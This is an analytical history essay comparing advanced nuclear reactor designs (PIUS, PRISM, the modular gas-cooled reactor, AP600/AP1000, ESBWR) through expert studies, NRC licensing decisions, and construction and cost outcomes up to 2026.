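In 1984, Oak Ridge National Laboratory began working with the University of Tennessee and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, on a broad comparison of reactor designs. In *Nuclear Power Options Viability Study*, Trauger, White and colleagues (1986) considered which reactors a US utility might order between 2000 and 2010. A design qualified if it could be ready in time, might compete with coal and relied heavily on passive safety. The group chose PIUS, the modular gas-cooled reactor, three sodium-cooled reactors including PRISM, and a small boiling water reactor from General Electric that led to SBWR. The passive-safety rule excluded the large light-water reactors that vendors were then improving, so the group examined these reactors, the main competitors to the chosen designs, in less detail.

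The group's seven criteria gave little reward for exceptional safety. A new reactor's calculated risk to the public only had to be no higher than that of the best modern light-water plants. The yearly chance of an event that would destroy the owner's investment had to be at most one in 10,000. The other criteria were cost, a complete design, NRC approval, a demonstration that the plant could be built on time and on budget, and technology the owner knew how to run.

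Trauger and colleagues thought all the designs might be viable, but had too little information to judge their costs. They accepted PIUS's claim to a week of passive cooling and thought the NRC could license it without major redesign, provided the agency accepted a reactor with no control rods. They saw an obvious advantage in the small boiling water reactor's similarity in operation to existing plants. Its first commercial unit could also serve as the demonstration. The gas-cooled reactor offered strong protection to the public, but Fort St. Vrain, an earlier gas-cooled plant in Colorado, had performed poorly. The group expected Fort St. Vrain's faults to discourage buyers, even though they came from equipment that the new design did not use.

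They were also wary of licensing reactors on the basis of tests. For the sodium-cooled reactors, they cautioned that nobody could fully test the effects of a severe earthquake, sabotage or interference with the air cooling, so regulators would still need extensive analysis. They added that utilities might find a working demonstration plant more convincing than a staged accident.

Trauger and colleagues questioned the cost argument for factory-built modules. The savings depended more on a large order for identical plants than on the type of reactor, and with such an order a vendor could also build standard light-water reactors in under five years. Some of the small reactors needed steel vessels as large as those of light-water plants with up to ten times the output. The group found that estimated construction costs for the modular plants were no higher than those of the best recent light-water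 plants, but only after scaling the light-water plants down to the same size. That adjustment raises a light-water plant's cost per kilowatt, and a utility with enough demand could have bought a full-size plant.

The group also interviewed decision-makers at five utilities. None was actively interested in building a nuclear plant of any kind. Utilities with good experience of light-water reactors would probably stay with them. Municipal utilities liked small modules because local voters might more readily approve capacity added in small steps.

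### The National Academies panel

A National Research Council committee published a larger comparison in 1992, in its report on the future of nuclear power. The Senate had asked for a study of how the United States could keep nuclear power as an option. The committee's members disagreed about whether it should, and did not try to settle that question.

The panel examined ten designs against seven criteria: safety, cost, suitability for the US market, the fuel cycle and its environmental effects, protection against sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, development risk, and ease of licensing. Vendors received the criteria in advance and presented their own designs. The panel considered weighting the criteria and adding up scores, but ranked the designs by professional judgement instead. Most of the designs existed mainly on paper, the information about them was "uncertain and often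 promotional", and numerical rankings would have looked more accurate than they were.

The vendors' figures below are some of the information the panel had. The ABWR and System 80+ were evolutionary light-water reactors with conventional emergency pumps.

| Design | Vendor's estimate of core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Vendor's estimate of generating cost, US cents per kilowatt-hour | Vendor's expected date of NRC certification |
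|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | Below 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 to 3.3 | 1991 |
| System 80+ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 | 1992 |
| AP600 | 1 to 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 1994 |
| SBWR | Goal below 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 to 4.1 | 1995 |
| PIUS | No credible accident found that would damage the core | 4.0 | Uncertain |
| Modular gas-cooled reactor | No fuel failure found down to 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 | 2002 |
| PRISM | Not yet determined | 3.1 to 5.1 | 2003 |

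The panel did not trust comparisons based on these figures, which made a reactor with ordinary pumps safer than AP600 and two of the rivals almost perfectly safe. The risk calculations were preliminary, most left out earthquakes and floods, and nobody had enough experience with the new components to know how often they would fail. Members expected all the designs to be safer than existing plants if they met their goals. They thought that making plants simpler, and so easier for operators to understand, might improve safety as much as any other change. But they warned that passive systems are still vulnerable to design errors, manufacturing defects and earthquakes, and they wanted every design to keep defence in depth.

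The panel concluded that the safety benefits of all the types "appear to be about equal", although it could make no meaningful numerical comparison of their safety. A lack of evidence that PIUS was safer than AP600 does not show that the two were equally safe. By treating them as equal, the panel removed the rivals' main argument and left cost and readiness as the deciding criteria.

The panel preferred EPRI's cost estimates to the vendors'. EPRI put construction at $1,300 per kilowatt for the large evolutionary reactors, $1,475 for the passive light-water designs and $1,725 for the gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, with an uncertainty of minus 30% to plus 80%. The large evolutionary reactors could therefore cost as much as $2,340 per kilowatt, and the gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors as little as about $1,210. The order is reliable only if errors affect all three estimates similarly,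 as a general rise in wages would, because an error specific to one design could change the order.

PIUS was not clearly more expensive than AP600, since its vendor's estimate of generating cost was only 0.1 cents higher. Its weakness was lack of experience, because the panel considered experience with other light-water reactors irrelevant to it, even though it used ordinary water and fuel rods. Members wanted at least a fairly large experiment that combined a chain reaction with the flow of pool water, which ASEA-Atom's electrically heated loop could not do. They thought PIUS would probably also need a full-scale first plant, but that AP600 and SBWR were close enough to existing reactors for the NRC to certify them without one.

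The gas-cooled reactor had more problems. Vendors had offered earlier versions for over 20 years without commercial success, and the panel was not convinced that the new one could do without a conventional containment. If the NRC required one, it would add to the cost and might interfere with the passive cooling. Each core would need about nine billion coated fuel particles. If one coating in 100,000 were defective, the core would contain 90,000 faulty particles, so the factory would have to maintain very high quality throughout its life. The vendors estimated the remaining development cost at about $1 billion, or $300 million to $600 million if the government chose the same type to make material for weapons.

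Based on these judgements, the National Research Council panel ranked the large evolutionary reactors and the passive light-water designs highest. It judged the gas-cooled reactor's market potential to be low and advised the Department of Energy to spend none of its commercial reactor budget on that design. The panel also recommended that PIUS receive no federal research money. It gave sodium-cooled reactors the highest priority for long-term development, mainly because they could produce new fuel if uranium became scarce rather than because of their safety.

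The panel also forecast that evolutionary reactors could be ready by 2000 and that builders could start on the first passive light-water plants soon afterwards, although members doubted that anyone would build one without government help. They did not expect PIUS, the gas-cooled reactor or a sodium-cooled reactor to enter commercial use in the United States for at least 20 years.

### Did the method favour the light-water reactor?

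Almost every number came from an organisation with an interest in the result. The vendors were selling their designs, and EPRI ran the utilities' programme to develop better light-water reactors. The panel acknowledged the vendors' interest, but preferred EPRI's estimates without discussing EPRI's own interest.

Experience also counted several times in the panel's assessment, because a familiar reactor had more reliable cost estimates, more willing buyers, less development risk and an easier route to a licence, and each of these advantages fell under a different criterion. A new design could gain them only by operating somewhere, and the panel advised against funding the work that might have led to a first PIUS or gas-cooled plant. Members recognised part of this problem in a footnote, where they accepted that their conclusions might "lock" the country into light-water technology for more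 than 20 years but said that research on alternatives could continue.

Even so, a preference for experience was reasonable. Fort St. Vrain had shown that ordinary equipment can cause a promising reactor to fail. The panel was also sceptical of the incumbents. It said that past US construction gave little assurance that the large light-water reactors would meet their cost and schedule targets, and it thought PIUS and the gas-cooled reactor might resist sabotage better than the passive light-water designs. Its method was suited to judging what a US utility could order around 2000, but much less to judging which reactor would be best after 20 years of development, because it gave little credit for how a design might improve.

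Some critics thought the panel and the vendors were both too generous. Arjun Makhijani and Scott Saleska, of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, argued in *The Nuclear Power Deception* (1996) that "inherently safe" was a misleading label for any of these reactors. A design could eliminate one cause of severe accidents but remain vulnerable to others, such as a graphite or sodium fire. Advocates could cite Mears and Goodjohn's calculation that doses outside the site would be low even if air entered a gas-cooled core. That answered the objection only if the calculation's assumptions about the fuel were correct, which the panel did not think anyone had yet shown.

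### The NRC's 1986 policy

The NRC had developed its rules around light-water reactors. When its staff reviewed gas-cooled or sodium-cooled plants, they aimed for a comparable level of safety, applying the existing rules where they fitted and otherwise using engineering judgement. Williams and King's *Development and Utilization of the NRC Policy Statement* traces the search for a clearer policy to a November 1983 meeting, when the commissioners discussed whether to encourage reactors with greater inherent safety.

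In a policy issued in July 1986, the NRC's commissioners invited designers to consult the agency early, before making a formal application. They required an advanced reactor to protect the public at least as well as the light-water reactors of the time. They also expected larger safety margins and encouraged passive and inherent features, but required neither. They said they might relax other requirements for a design with better safety characteristics.

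In guidance on the policy, Williams and King called operating experience the most direct, least expensive and preferred way to show that the NRC could license a design. For reactors that differed greatly from proven technology, the staff favoured a full-scale prototype, though the policy did not always require one. Like the Oak Ridge group, Williams and King noted that a prototype test would provide little information about earthquakes, sabotage or a badly damaged core. The NRC could not fill the gaps in experience itself because the law barred it from developing new reactors for the market.

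One commissioner, James Asselstine, dissented. He objected that the policy encouraged better reactors without demanding them, and that it gave no guidance on containment, power density or whether a new type needed a prototype. He wrote that the country could not afford future designs with a 50% chance of a core meltdown every 10 to 20 years among 100 reactors. The implied frequency λ follows from

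$$1-e^{-100\lambda T}=0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 2}{100\,T}$$

where T is the period in years. This gives between one meltdown in 1,400 reactor-years and one in 2,900, which is about 7 to 14 times the core damage frequency that Gangloff later gave for a typical existing plant.

Another commissioner, Frederick Bernthal, replied that detailed specifications would exceed the agency's mandate and competence. He added that some advanced reactors might need less containment than existing plants, so a fixed rule could exclude a good design. His point was reasonable, but without fixed rules, designers of the rival reactors could not know how much credit the NRC would give a safer core until it had reviewed the design in detail. Asselstine also noted that some in the industry were already writing requirements for the next generation of plants, which he thought the NRC should have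 been doing too.

### The 1993 decisions on the rivals

The Department of Energy submitted PRISM to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for early review in November 1986. NRC staff gave the reactor's full name as "Power Reactor Inherently Safe Module" in a draft evaluation issued in 1989. They changed this to "Power Reactor Innovative Small Module" in the final version, which they completed after General Electric had added the containment dome and separate shutdown device. The staff found "no obvious impediments" to licensing PRISM, but they had reviewed only a conceptual design and did not approve it.

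The reviews of PRISM, the gas-cooled reactor and PIUS raised questions that the staff could not answer from existing rules. On 30 July, Chilk (1993) recorded the commissioners' decisions on ten of them in *SECY-93-092*.

The commissioners approved a common approach to selecting accidents, based on engineering judgement and supported by risk calculations. For PRISM, the staff considered any accident that might happen once among 100 reactors operating for 100 years, or once in 10,000 reactor-years. Because the design was unfinished, they lowered the cut-off to once in 100,000 reactor-years. General Electric had to analyse these accidents with cautious assumptions and without relying on ordinary commercial equipment. It also had to use realistic estimates to study rarer accidents with several failures, and some extreme events that the staff chose by judgement in case the risk calculations had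 missed something.

For light-water reactors, the NRC traditionally assumed that a severe accident would release a fixed amount of radioactivity from the core. Designers of the rival reactors wanted to calculate the release from the behaviour of their own fuel. The NRC staff agreed, provided the designers had enough data on the fuel and could model each barrier between it and the outside air. Commissioner Kenneth Rogers doubted that enough information existed for any of the designs.

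The commissioners approved a performance test for containment rather than requiring the rival reactors to copy the light-water design. The staff would assume that the core had been damaged and check how much radioactivity escaped. For about 24 hours the containment could leak no faster than the safety analysis assumed, and after that it still had to prevent an uncontrolled release. In principle the gas-cooled reactor could pass without a conventional containment. But the commissioners also told the staff to consider a break in which air would rise through the reactor's hot core as through a chimney, set fire to the graphite and destroy the fuel coatings.

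The designers of PRISM hoped to shrink the emergency planning zone to the site boundary, so that nobody would need to rehearse evacuations outside it. The commissioners said it was too early to decide. They kept the existing rules for ongoing reviews but told the staff to propose technical criteria for relaxing those rules.

The commissioners were flexible on other points. They accepted that PIUS need not be rejected for lacking control rods, or PRISM for having a positive void coefficient. They also thought a single, completely passive system for removing decay heat might be acceptable. In each case the designer would have to show that the reactor was safe enough without the usual feature.

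The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent safety advisers, criticised this approach in *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS) and CANDU* (1993). The committee warned that the NRC staff was adding extra caution because the designs were incomplete, and that once this caution had shaped a design, the vendor would struggle to persuade the staff to relax it, even with better information. It also wanted numerical criteria to replace phrases such as "appropriate conservatisms", which left important policy choices to individual reviewers.

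Several questions about the rival reactors also had to wait for decisions about passive light-water reactors, so AP600 and SBWR were setting precedents for their competitors. The staff planned to use the same approach to backup cooling for both groups of reactors, but had not yet set the requirements. The commissioners told the staff to decide which parts of the passive light-water plants counted as safety equipment before considering the gas-cooled reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the gas-cooled reactor was different enough to need its own criteria.

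The table combines the main demands from the panel and the NRC.

| | PIUS | Modular gas-cooled reactor | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main technical proof | The pool and loop stay separate in normal operation, and pool water stops a real chain reaction | Mass-produced fuel keeps its coatings intact in a long accident, including one in which air enters the core | The metal fuel performs as predicted, and sodium boiling would not have unacceptable consequences |
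| First plant | Probably a full-scale plant | A demonstration plant | A prototype for safety tests |
| Main licensing question | Can the reactor do without control rods? | Can coated fuel replace a conventional containment? | Can one passive system remove all the decay heat? |

### Why the early reviews ended

The NRC did not reject any of the three rival designs. By March 1993 it was already reconsidering how much staff time to give them, according to its record of its reply to a letter of concern. Congress ended federal development of the sodium-cooled reactor in 1994 and soon stopped paying for the gas-cooled one, while ABB Atom found no buyer for PIUS. The designs had no sponsor to pay for fuel tests, a detailed design and a first plant, so the NRC had nothing further to review.

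PRISM would have needed many more years even with funding. General Electric told the NRC that the law called for an application for preliminary approval by September 1996, and that an application for certification would come many years later. The review had produced a list of questions for the company, but answering them would have required a much larger programme.

### Certifying AP600

Westinghouse applied to the NRC for certification of its AP600 design in June 1992. The design had sponsors, test loops and a market that utilities had helped define, but the NRC's rules did not fully fit it. A National Academies panel had urged the agency to rethink its regulations from first principles, particularly for passive light-water reactors, because most of the existing rules assumed active safety systems.

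The backup pumps and diesel generators were the clearest example. Holding them all to the strict manufacturing, testing and maintenance standards for safety equipment would have eliminated much of the saving from passive cooling, but if the NRC had ignored them, it would have been relying entirely on passive systems with no operating history.

The NRC compromised with a policy called regulatory treatment of non-safety systems. Westinghouse had to repeat its risk calculation without the non-safety backups to check whether the plant still met the agency's goals of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large release in a million. Extra requirements would apply to any backup the plant needed to meet those goals, and to equipment needed to satisfy certain rules on power failures and failed shutdowns or to keep the plant safe after the first three days.

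Even without the backups, AP600's calculated core damage frequency was about 13 times lower than the first goal. Because the passive systems were new, the NRC still wanted some assurance that important backups would work. Westinghouse agreed to availability controls, which specify how often an operator should test equipment such as the diesel generators and how quickly to repair it. Unlike the limits on safety equipment, these controls do not require the reactor to shut down when a backup is out of service.

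The dispute over removing radioactive particles from the containment air ended with a similar compromise. During the review, Westinghouse added another active backup to the passive design, a spray that draws on the fire-protection system, but did not class it as safety equipment.

NRC staff approved the final AP600 design in September 1998, and the commissioners certified it in December 1999. Westinghouse had expected certification in 1994. In 1997, the agency had certified ABWR and System 80+, which use conventional emergency pumps.

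### AP1000 and ESBWR

Westinghouse applied for certification of the larger AP1000 in 2002 and could draw on much of the AP600 evidence as well as the new tests in the Oregon loop. The NRC certified AP1000 in January 2006, less than four years after the application, compared with more than seven years for AP600.

Westinghouse then changed the design, partly to meet a 2009 rule requiring new plants to be assessed for the impact of a large aircraft. In the outer building, which holds up the roof tank, it replaced much of the reinforced concrete with concrete sandwiched between steel plates. John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, objected that part of the new wall was too brittle and might fail in an earthquake. His colleagues accepted the company's analysis and tests, and the commissioners certified the amended design in December 2011.

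General Electric had also applied for certification of the SBWR in 1992, but abandoned the application in 1996 because the plant was too small to compete. It applied again in 2005 with the ESBWR. NRC staff approved the final design in 2011, but then found problems in the company's analysis of the steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes droplets from steam before it goes to the turbine. Conventional boiling water reactors also have steam dryers, which play no part in passive cooling. Resolving these problems delayed certification until October 2014.

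## Orders, construction and operation

The NRC certified the AP600 in December 1999, but nobody ordered one. By then, US utilities had cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974, and those that needed new capacity were building gas-fired plants.

### The 36-month promise

Westinghouse marketed the larger AP1000 as taking 36 months to build, from first concrete to fuel loading, and said a pair of reactors would produce electricity for less than $36 per megawatt-hour, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The schedule relied on factories making more than 300 modules, which were large sections of the plant, while other crews worked on the site. The Japanese construction company Obayashi reviewed the plan and concluded that 36 months was more than enough in Japan.

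The review was only partly independent. Obayashi used Japanese labour rates and productivity but took the quantities and drawings from Westinghouse. It could estimate how long a crew would take to assemble the plant as drawn, but it could not tell whether the drawings were complete or whether the modules would arrive on time and fit together.

Still, an experienced team could build a large reactor that quickly. The first ABWR, one of the evolutionary designs, began supplying Japan's grid in January 1996, 39 months after workers poured its first concrete.

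### Nine years in China

China ordered the first four AP1000s in 2007, two each for Sanmen and Haiyang on its east coast. In 2008 US utilities signed contracts for two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at the Virgil C. Summer site in South Carolina.

| Reactor | First concrete | Original target for operation | Commercial operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | April 2009 | 2013 | September 2018 | 9 years 5 months |
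| Haiyang 1 | September 2009 | 2014 | October 2018 | 9 years 1 month |
| Sanmen 2 | December 2009 | 2014 | November 2018 | 8 years 11 months |
| Haiyang 2 | June 2010 | 2015 | January 2019 | 8 years 7 months |
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | 2016 | July 2023 | 10 years 4 months |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | 2017 | April 2024 | 10 years 5 months |
| Summer 2 | March 2013 | 2016 | Owners abandoned it in July 2017 | – |
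| Summer 3 | November 2013 | 2019 | Owners abandoned it in July 2017 | – |

Sanmen 1 received its first fuel nine years after its first concrete was poured, three times the promised 36 months. Much of the delay came from the four main pumps that drive water through the core in normal operation. Each has its motor and pump in one sealed casing, so there is no shaft seal to leak, and no manufacturer had made one this large for a power reactor. The pumps failed tests, and in 2013 a piece broke off an impeller. The American manufacturer did not deliver acceptable pumps to Sanmen until late 2015, two years after the reactor's original start date.

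Li Yulun, a former vice-president of China National Nuclear Corporation, complained in 2013 that the design kept changing. He also doubted the manufacturer's claim that the pumps, which had no operating history, could run for 60 years without maintenance. By then the estimated cost of the Sanmen pair had risen from about 32 billion yuan to about 40 billion, or roughly $2,500 per kilowatt. Even with the later delays, the Chinese plants cost far less than the American ones.

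### Vogtle, Summer and the bankruptcy

The American projects had problems before crews poured the first concrete. In 2012 inspectors found that reinforcing bars for Vogtle's foundation did not match the certified design, and the owners lost months getting the change approved. The modules caused bigger problems because a factory in Louisiana delivered many of them late, with defects or incomplete paperwork, and crews had to repair and finish them on site.

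Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began, because certification had settled the safety design but not every detail a construction crew needed. Bechtel, an engineering company that reviewed the Summer project for its owners, reported in 2016 that engineering was still incomplete, that crews often could not build what the drawings showed, and that productivity was poor. *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026) reports that nearly 200 licence amendments were approved during Vogtle's construction and startup, more than one a month for 12 years.

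Westinghouse and its construction partner also fought over who should pay for the delays. In 2015 Westinghouse bought the partner's nuclear construction business, which ended the dispute but left Westinghouse responsible for most of the cost overruns. It lost about $9 billion on its reactor projects and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the losses nearly ruined its parent company, Toshiba. Westinghouse emerged from bankruptcy in August 2018 under a new owner.

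Without a contractor to pay for further overruns, the owners of Summer stopped work in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The chief executive of the lead utility later went to prison for misleading investors about the project's progress. In 2025 the other owner, Santee Cooper, opened talks with Brookfield, one of Westinghouse's current owners, about finishing the reactors.

Vogtle's owners carried on and hired Bechtel to run construction, but some of the old problems persisted. Although the AP1000 needs far less cable than a conventional plant, the NRC found in 2021 that workers had installed cables for separate safety systems too close together, and crews had to redo much of the electrical work.

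Vogtle cost about $35 billion, including financing, compared with an original budget of about $14 billion. Without financing, the final cost was roughly $12,000 per kilowatt. The price promised in the early 2000s was $1,100 to $1,200 per kilowatt, or about $2,000 in 2023 dollars, a sixth of the actual cost. The comparison is harsh because the promise was for the third plant in a series.

Much of the increase came before construction. The owners' original budget, again without financing, was about $4,300 per kilowatt, already three times Westinghouse's advertised figure adjusted for inflation. The budget then nearly tripled during construction.

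Delay also adds to the cost through interest. If a builder spends money evenly over T years and borrows at an annual rate r, the total bill is

$$\text{total} = \text{construction cost}\times\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 7% interest, financing adds 11% to the cost of a three-year project and 45% to that of a ten-year project. Extending a project from three years to ten therefore raises its total cost by about 30%, even with no extra labour or materials.

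### How much of the overrun came from passive cooling?

Some of the trouble came from the passive design. Builders had little experience with the steel-and-concrete walls of the outer building that supports the roof tank. The large explosive valves were also new. Westinghouse had to resolve 51 issues, including one about these valves, before Britain's nuclear regulator accepted the AP1000 design in 2017.

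Westinghouse also discovered after certification that less condensed steam would run back from the containment wall to the large cooling tank than it had assumed, and it had to redesign the gutters that collect the water. The main pumps are a borderline case because they do not provide emergency cooling but do make passive cooling easier, since they have no seals to leak when the power fails.

Nobody can calculate each cause's exact share, because the owners reported costs by contract, not by design feature. But comparing the AP1000 with reactors that rely on pumps in an emergency gives a rough estimate.

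| Reactor | Emergency cooling | First concrete | First power to the grid | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan (ABWR) | Pumps | November 1992 | January 1996 | 39 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | Pumps | August 2005 | March 2022 | 199 |
| Taishan 1, China (EPR) | Pumps | November 2009 | June 2018 | 103 |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates (APR1400) | Pumps | July 2012 | August 2020 | 97 |
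| Sanmen 1, China (AP1000) | Passive | April 2009 | June 2018 | 110 |
| Vogtle 3, United States (AP1000) | Passive | March 2013 | April 2023 | 121 |

Sanmen and Taishan are the most useful pair to compare. Chinese state companies started building both in 2009, using foreign designs that were new to China, and both took about nine years. Sanmen uses passive cooling, while Taishan's EPR, a large European pressurized water reactor, has four sets of emergency pumps. Meanwhile, Chinese companies finished more familiar reactors in five or six years. An unfamiliar design therefore explains the delay at Sanmen better than passive cooling does.

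Like the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, the Japanese ABWR was the first of its kind, but its builders finished on schedule. They had a largely complete design, and their suppliers and crews had been building reactors steadily for years. Westinghouse had none of these advantages in Georgia, where the industry had barely built anything for a generation. Unfinished engineering, defective modules and weak management probably caused most of the overrun at Vogtle, and passive cooling a small part. Vogtle has fewer valves, pumps and pipes, but it is still one of the most expensive power plants ever built, so passive cooling did not deliver the saving its designers had expected.

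### ESBWR and its smaller successor

The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists ESBWR licences for Fermi 3 in Michigan, issued in 2015, and North Anna 3 in Virginia, issued in 2017. Neither owner has started building.

General Electric's nuclear business then shrank the design into the BWRX-300, which produces about 300 MWe, a fifth of ESBWR's output. It keeps natural circulation and the isolation condensers. Valves fixed directly to the reactor vessel can shut off a broken pipe, so the plant does not need ESBWR's large pools for refilling the reactor.

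Ontario approved construction of the first BWRX-300 at Darlington in May 2025, with completion planned for 2030. The budget for four reactors is C$20.9 billion, or about US$12,500 per kilowatt, which is similar to Vogtle's cost without financing. The first unit includes first-of-a-kind costs, and later ones may be cheaper. The BWRX-300 has half the output of the 600 MWe SBWR, which General Electric had dropped as too small.

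### What six operating reactors can show

By December 2026 the six completed AP1000s had run for about 38 reactor-years in commercial service, 32 of them in China. The Chinese units have typically produced about 90% of their maximum output, a good result for a new design. The main exception was Sanmen 2, which was shut for much of 2019 after one of its main pumps failed. A fault in a pump of the same design delayed the start of Vogtle 4 by several months.

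The passive equipment has also had faults. During Vogtle 3's startup tests, engineers found a pipe vibrating in the backup cooling system and had to add support before continuing. The fault was minor and easy to fix, but engineers could not have found it using the models at Oregon State or in Italy, because it depended on how workers had installed that pipe.

Startup tests also provided some full-scale evidence about passive cooling. In the first plants, engineers ran the heat exchanger in the large tank, circulated hot water through the makeup tanks and opened depressurization valves to release steam. They did most of these tests before loading fuel, using heat from the main pumps. The tests showed that individual systems worked, but not how the systems would work together in an accident.

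No accident has yet required the whole sequence either. The reactors have operated for 38 reactor-years without core damage, which is only enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the core damage rate is below about one in 13 per reactor-year. That limit is far too high to test Westinghouse's calculated rate of one in four million.

The explosive valves are hard to test even one at a time, because firing one in place destroys parts of it and may open the reactor's piping. US practice is to remove a fifth of the explosive charges every two years and fire them in a test device. An AP1000 has 12 of these valves, so it would test slightly more than one charge a year. If all six reactors did this and every charge fired, the 46 or so results would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 15. The manufacturers' tests provide further evidence, but operating plants will add to it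 very slowly.

### The orders of 2026

Interest in the AP1000 continued after the problems at Vogtle. World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) gives Westinghouse's count of 12 under construction, in addition to the four operating in China and the two at Vogtle. China builds its own version, the CAP1000. Work on Sanmen 3 began in June 2022, and its owner plans to start it in 2027. On that schedule, construction would take about five years, roughly half as long as Sanmen 1 took but still well over the time originally promised.

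The American plans depend heavily on government money. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for parts with long delivery times, enough for up to ten AP1000s. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) reports that each loan would cover two reactors at one site, and that Westinghouse and a partner would each have to commit $500 million first. Westinghouse had letters of intent, which are not orders, from seven possible partners. Spread over ten reactors, the loans come to about $1,570 per kilowatt. Adjusted for inflation, that is three-quarters of what Westinghouse once expected a complete plant to cost, though the loans would cover only the parts with long delivery times.

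In October the US Department of Commerce outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea to build six AP1000s and two Korean APR1400s in the United States. According to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026), $100 billion is for construction and $20 billion for contingencies. The eight reactors would produce about 9,500 MWe, so the construction budget is about $10,500 per kilowatt before contingencies. The planners evidently do not expect costs far below Vogtle's. The governments had not yet named the sites or settled commercial terms.

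The APR1400 is a conventional design that uses emergency pumps and descends from the evolutionary System 80+. The US government is therefore planning to build both passive and conventional light-water reactors under the same agreement.

Poland, which plans three AP1000s, is closer to a commercial contract. In September its state nuclear company agreed on the main commercial terms with a consortium led by Westinghouse and Bechtel (Proctor 2026, *Bechtel-Westinghouse Group, PEJ Agree on Terms for Poland's First Nuclear Power Plant*).

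The NRC first certified the AP1000 design for 15 years. *Extending the Duration of the AP1000 Design Certification* (Federal Register, 2021) added five years, and a later rule (Federal Register, 2025) replaced the 15-year term for all designs with a 40-year term, which extended the AP1000's certification to 2046. In April 2026 Westinghouse requested an early renewal that would include the changes made at Vogtle, so that later builders would not need separate approval for them. In October the NRC announced a renewal through 2066.

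The NRC had used a direct final rule for the renewal, a quick procedure that the agency abandons if it receives a significant objection. According to EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule*, the NRC received an adverse comment on a companion proposal and withdrew the renewal on 4 December. The existing certification runs to 2046, so the withdrawal does not stop anyone from ordering an AP1000. But it delays approval of the updated design, and a new applicant may have to repeat some of the approvals that Vogtle's owners obtained.

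### Permits for the rivals' descendants

The modular gas-cooled reactor returned to the United States as X-energy's Xe-100. Each reactor produces 80 MW of electricity from 200 MW of heat, which is within the limit of 200 to 250 MW that Lidsky had set for a module. Its coated fuel particles are in graphite balls, as in the German design. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four Xe-100s at Dow's chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. The NRC (2026) described it as the third advanced-reactor construction permit of the year and the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years.

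The review took 18 months and dealt with several questions that the commissioners had left open in 1993. X-energy expects the design to need an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional light-water plant, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). This is close to Mears and Goodjohn's earlier figure of 425 metres. The small zone is commercially valuable to Dow, which wants high-temperature steam as well as electricity and needs the reactors close to its factory.

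Dow has not decided to build the plant. It plans to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the reactors could start in the early 2030s. They would also need an operating licence before anyone could load fuel.

PRISM's nearest descendant, Natrium, is further along. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, developed it with General Electric's nuclear business. Natrium's output of 345 MWe is more than twice that of a PRISM reactor. The plant will store heat in tanks of molten salt, so it can sell more electricity when prices are high. The salt also separates the sodium from the steam generators, which reduces the risk of a sodium-water reaction.

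TerraPower announced the official start of construction at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in April 2026, after the NRC had issued a construction permit. In September its lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project because the two companies could not agree on terms for the next phase. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that TerraPower will seek new bids for the main contract, while Bechtel finishes a separate building for testing and handling sodium.

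TerraPower still plans to bring the reactor into service in 2031, as Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*. By mid-October, it had not named a replacement for Bechtel. Meadows (2026) reported in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* that Bechtel had been considering about seven proposals for temporary housing, and that its departure left the town unsure where the construction workers would live. Vogtle's history suggests that changing contractors early in a first-of-a-kind project can be expensive, and TerraPower has not yet reached the most difficult stages of construction.

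Nobody has built or ordered a PIUS, and no vendor offers one. In 2000 ABB sold its nuclear business, including the Swedish company that had designed PIUS, to the owner of Westinghouse. The combined company put its effort into the AP1000.

### The 1992 forecasts

The National Academies panel, along with the vendors and EPRI, had made forecasts specific enough to compare with this record.

| Forecast in the 1992 report | Outcome by December 2026 |
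|---|---|
| Evolutionary light-water reactors ready by 2000 | Correct for the technology: ABWR was running in Japan by 1996 and the NRC certified two designs in 1997. Nobody has built either in the United States. |
| Construction of passive light-water reactors soon after 2000, though probably not without government help | Construction began in China in 2009 and at Vogtle in 2013. Vogtle had about $12 billion in federal loan guarantees. |
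| Passive light-water reactors at $1,475 per kilowatt, or up to 80% more | Vogtle cost about twice the top of this range, after inflation. |
| No US commercial use of PIUS, gas-cooled or sodium-cooled reactors for at least 20 years | Correct: none after 34 years. The earliest planned date is 2031. |
| Vendors' dates for certification: gas-cooled reactor 2002, PRISM 2003 | Neither design reached certification. Their descendants received construction permits in 2026. |

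The panel judged the order in which the designs would arrive much better than their dates or costs. Its forecast for the rivals was correct, although it had also advised against federal funding for PIUS and the gas-cooled reactor that might have changed the outcome. The cost error matters more for judging the panel's reasoning, because it had preferred light-water reactors partly on the grounds that experience made their cost estimates more reliable. The first American AP1000s cost far more than even the pessimistic end of the range.

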